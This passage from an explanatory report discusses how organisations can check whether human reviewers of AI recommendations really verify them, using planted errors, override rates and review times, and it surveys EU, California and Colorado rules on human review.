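An AI can be confident and wrong, and this method would give those errors the least review time, so the organisation might never learn about them. Reserving a few reviews for randomly chosen cases would show how many errors the risk score misses. In the example, choosing two of the ten cases at random instead of by risk score would catch fewer errors now, but it would show whether the score still works.

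### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can't tell from approvals alone whether its reviewers would notice a mistake. It can find out by planting recommendations it knows are wrong among the real ones, and making sure they don't take effect if approved. The share of planted recommendations they override is an estimate of the reviewers' catch rate. To work out sensitivity (d′), the organisation also needs the false override rate, which it can estimate by having an expert thoroughly recheck some real cases.

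Small tests are imprecise. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for the true catch rate runs from about 27% to 73%. Results for a whole team are more precise, but they can hide one reviewer who approves everything.

Planted errors also have to resemble the AI's own. The DARPA contest's organisers could report that the AI systems found 86% of the planted flaws because they knew there were 63. The systems also found 18 previously unknown real flaws, but nobody knows how many real ones they missed.

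Ghanem draws on earlier work on software reliability to propose a measure of how far planted flaws can mislead. The measure is a checker's miss rate on the AI's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. A ratio of 1 means the checker does equally well on both, and a higher ratio means the AI and the checker tend to fail on the same cases.

In an invented example, half of all cases are easy and half are hard. The AI errs in 2% of easy cases and 18% of hard ones, and the reviewer misses 20% of errors in easy cases and 80% in hard ones. If test errors were planted evenly across all cases, the reviewer would miss 50% of them. But the AI makes most of its errors in hard cases, so the reviewer misses 74% of the AI's errors, about 1.5 times the test estimate. The face-matching experiment had the same problem, because the system made its errors on pairs that people also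 found hard.

Ghanem points out that a person who reads the AI's recommendation before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. A test with planted errors should therefore show them exactly as real recommendations appear, including the layout, confidence figure and explanation.

Planted errors can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and planted errors double the rate to 10%, a reviewer who knows this has good reason to be more suspicious. The invented reviewer's catch rate in ten-second reviews would rise from 11% to 24%, and the false override rate from 0.3% to 1.3%. Becker and colleagues found that test cases can reduce misses of real targets in visual search. This effect can be welcome, but results from a period of frequent tests may not apply after the tests stop. Reviewers may also learn to look for the kinds of error their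 employer tends to plant.

### What override rates and review times can show

The override rate limits the share of errors a reviewer can catch. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and a reviewer overrides 0.1% of all recommendations, the reviewer catches at most 2% of the errors, even if every override is right. An organisation can therefore recognise some useless reviews without planting test errors, if it knows the AI's error rate. Thoroughly rechecking 400 random cases would estimate an error rate of 5% to within about two percentage points.

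An override rate equal to the error rate doesn't prove that the review works. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, a reviewer could match that rate by overriding one in 20 at random. A very low override rate may reflect a sensible policy rather than carelessness, since approving almost everything can be best when reviews are short. It may also mean that the reviewer lacks authority. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into categories between 2014 and 2019. Employment advisers were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this.

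Review times can also help an employer spot approvals given without checking. The employer can have several competent people judge cases with known answers under different time limits, and find the shortest limit at which they do better than chance. An approval that takes less time than that almost certainly involved no verification, unless the reviewer had studied the case beforehand. The employer should count the reviews that fall below this time rather than rely on the average, and should set a separate benchmark for each kind of case.

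A long review time is weak evidence of careful review, because a reviewer can leave a case open and do something else. Rewarding speed also causes problems. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that demanded repayment of supposed welfare overpayments, staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices. According to the EDPS, many processed the notices without proper review, partly because performance targets favoured volume over accuracy.

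### What the rules say about review time

The EDPS's paper has the most direct advice, which is that organisations should give reviewers enough time and that the right amount depends on the decision. For example, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the person is breaking the law. The paper gives no figure for either task. It also says that it offers no legal interpretation, so its advice is guidance, not a binding rule.

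Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but it doesn't set a minimum review time. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from cameras, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

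From 1 January 2027, California's rules on automated decisions will count a decision as involving a human only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the AI's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Time matters only indirectly, because the reviewer needs enough of it to do the analysis.

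Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that mention review time. The adopted text, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), presumes that an AI system's score or recommendation about a candidate materially influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial other information and "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so, along with the authority and expertise. The rules don't define that time in seconds.

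The evidence can also include a decision that went against the AI's output, but this by itself is weak proof of real review. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, one option in an earlier draft would have let employers show that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the AI's output. That would be stronger evidence.

The Colorado rules do set deadlines for a different kind of review, in which a rejected candidate asks for a human to reconsider the decision. The employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist. These deadlines limit how long the candidate waits, but a reviewer could meet them by looking at the file for only ten seconds. The ban on AI assistance should stop a second recommendation from swaying the reviewer, but it also rules out AI tools that could find relevant evidence faster.

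What companies tell people about these reviews may reveal little. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) included a sample notice telling a student that "a human reviewer verified the outcome" of a scholarship decision. The student couldn't tell from that sentence whether the reviewer had read the application or only clicked a button.

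Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its practical effect is uncertain. On 3 December 2026, Staney reported that the rules weren't yet final and that a court order had paused enforcement until two weeks after a ruling in a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. So it may be a while before anyone has to decide how much time is "reasonably necessary" for a particular review.
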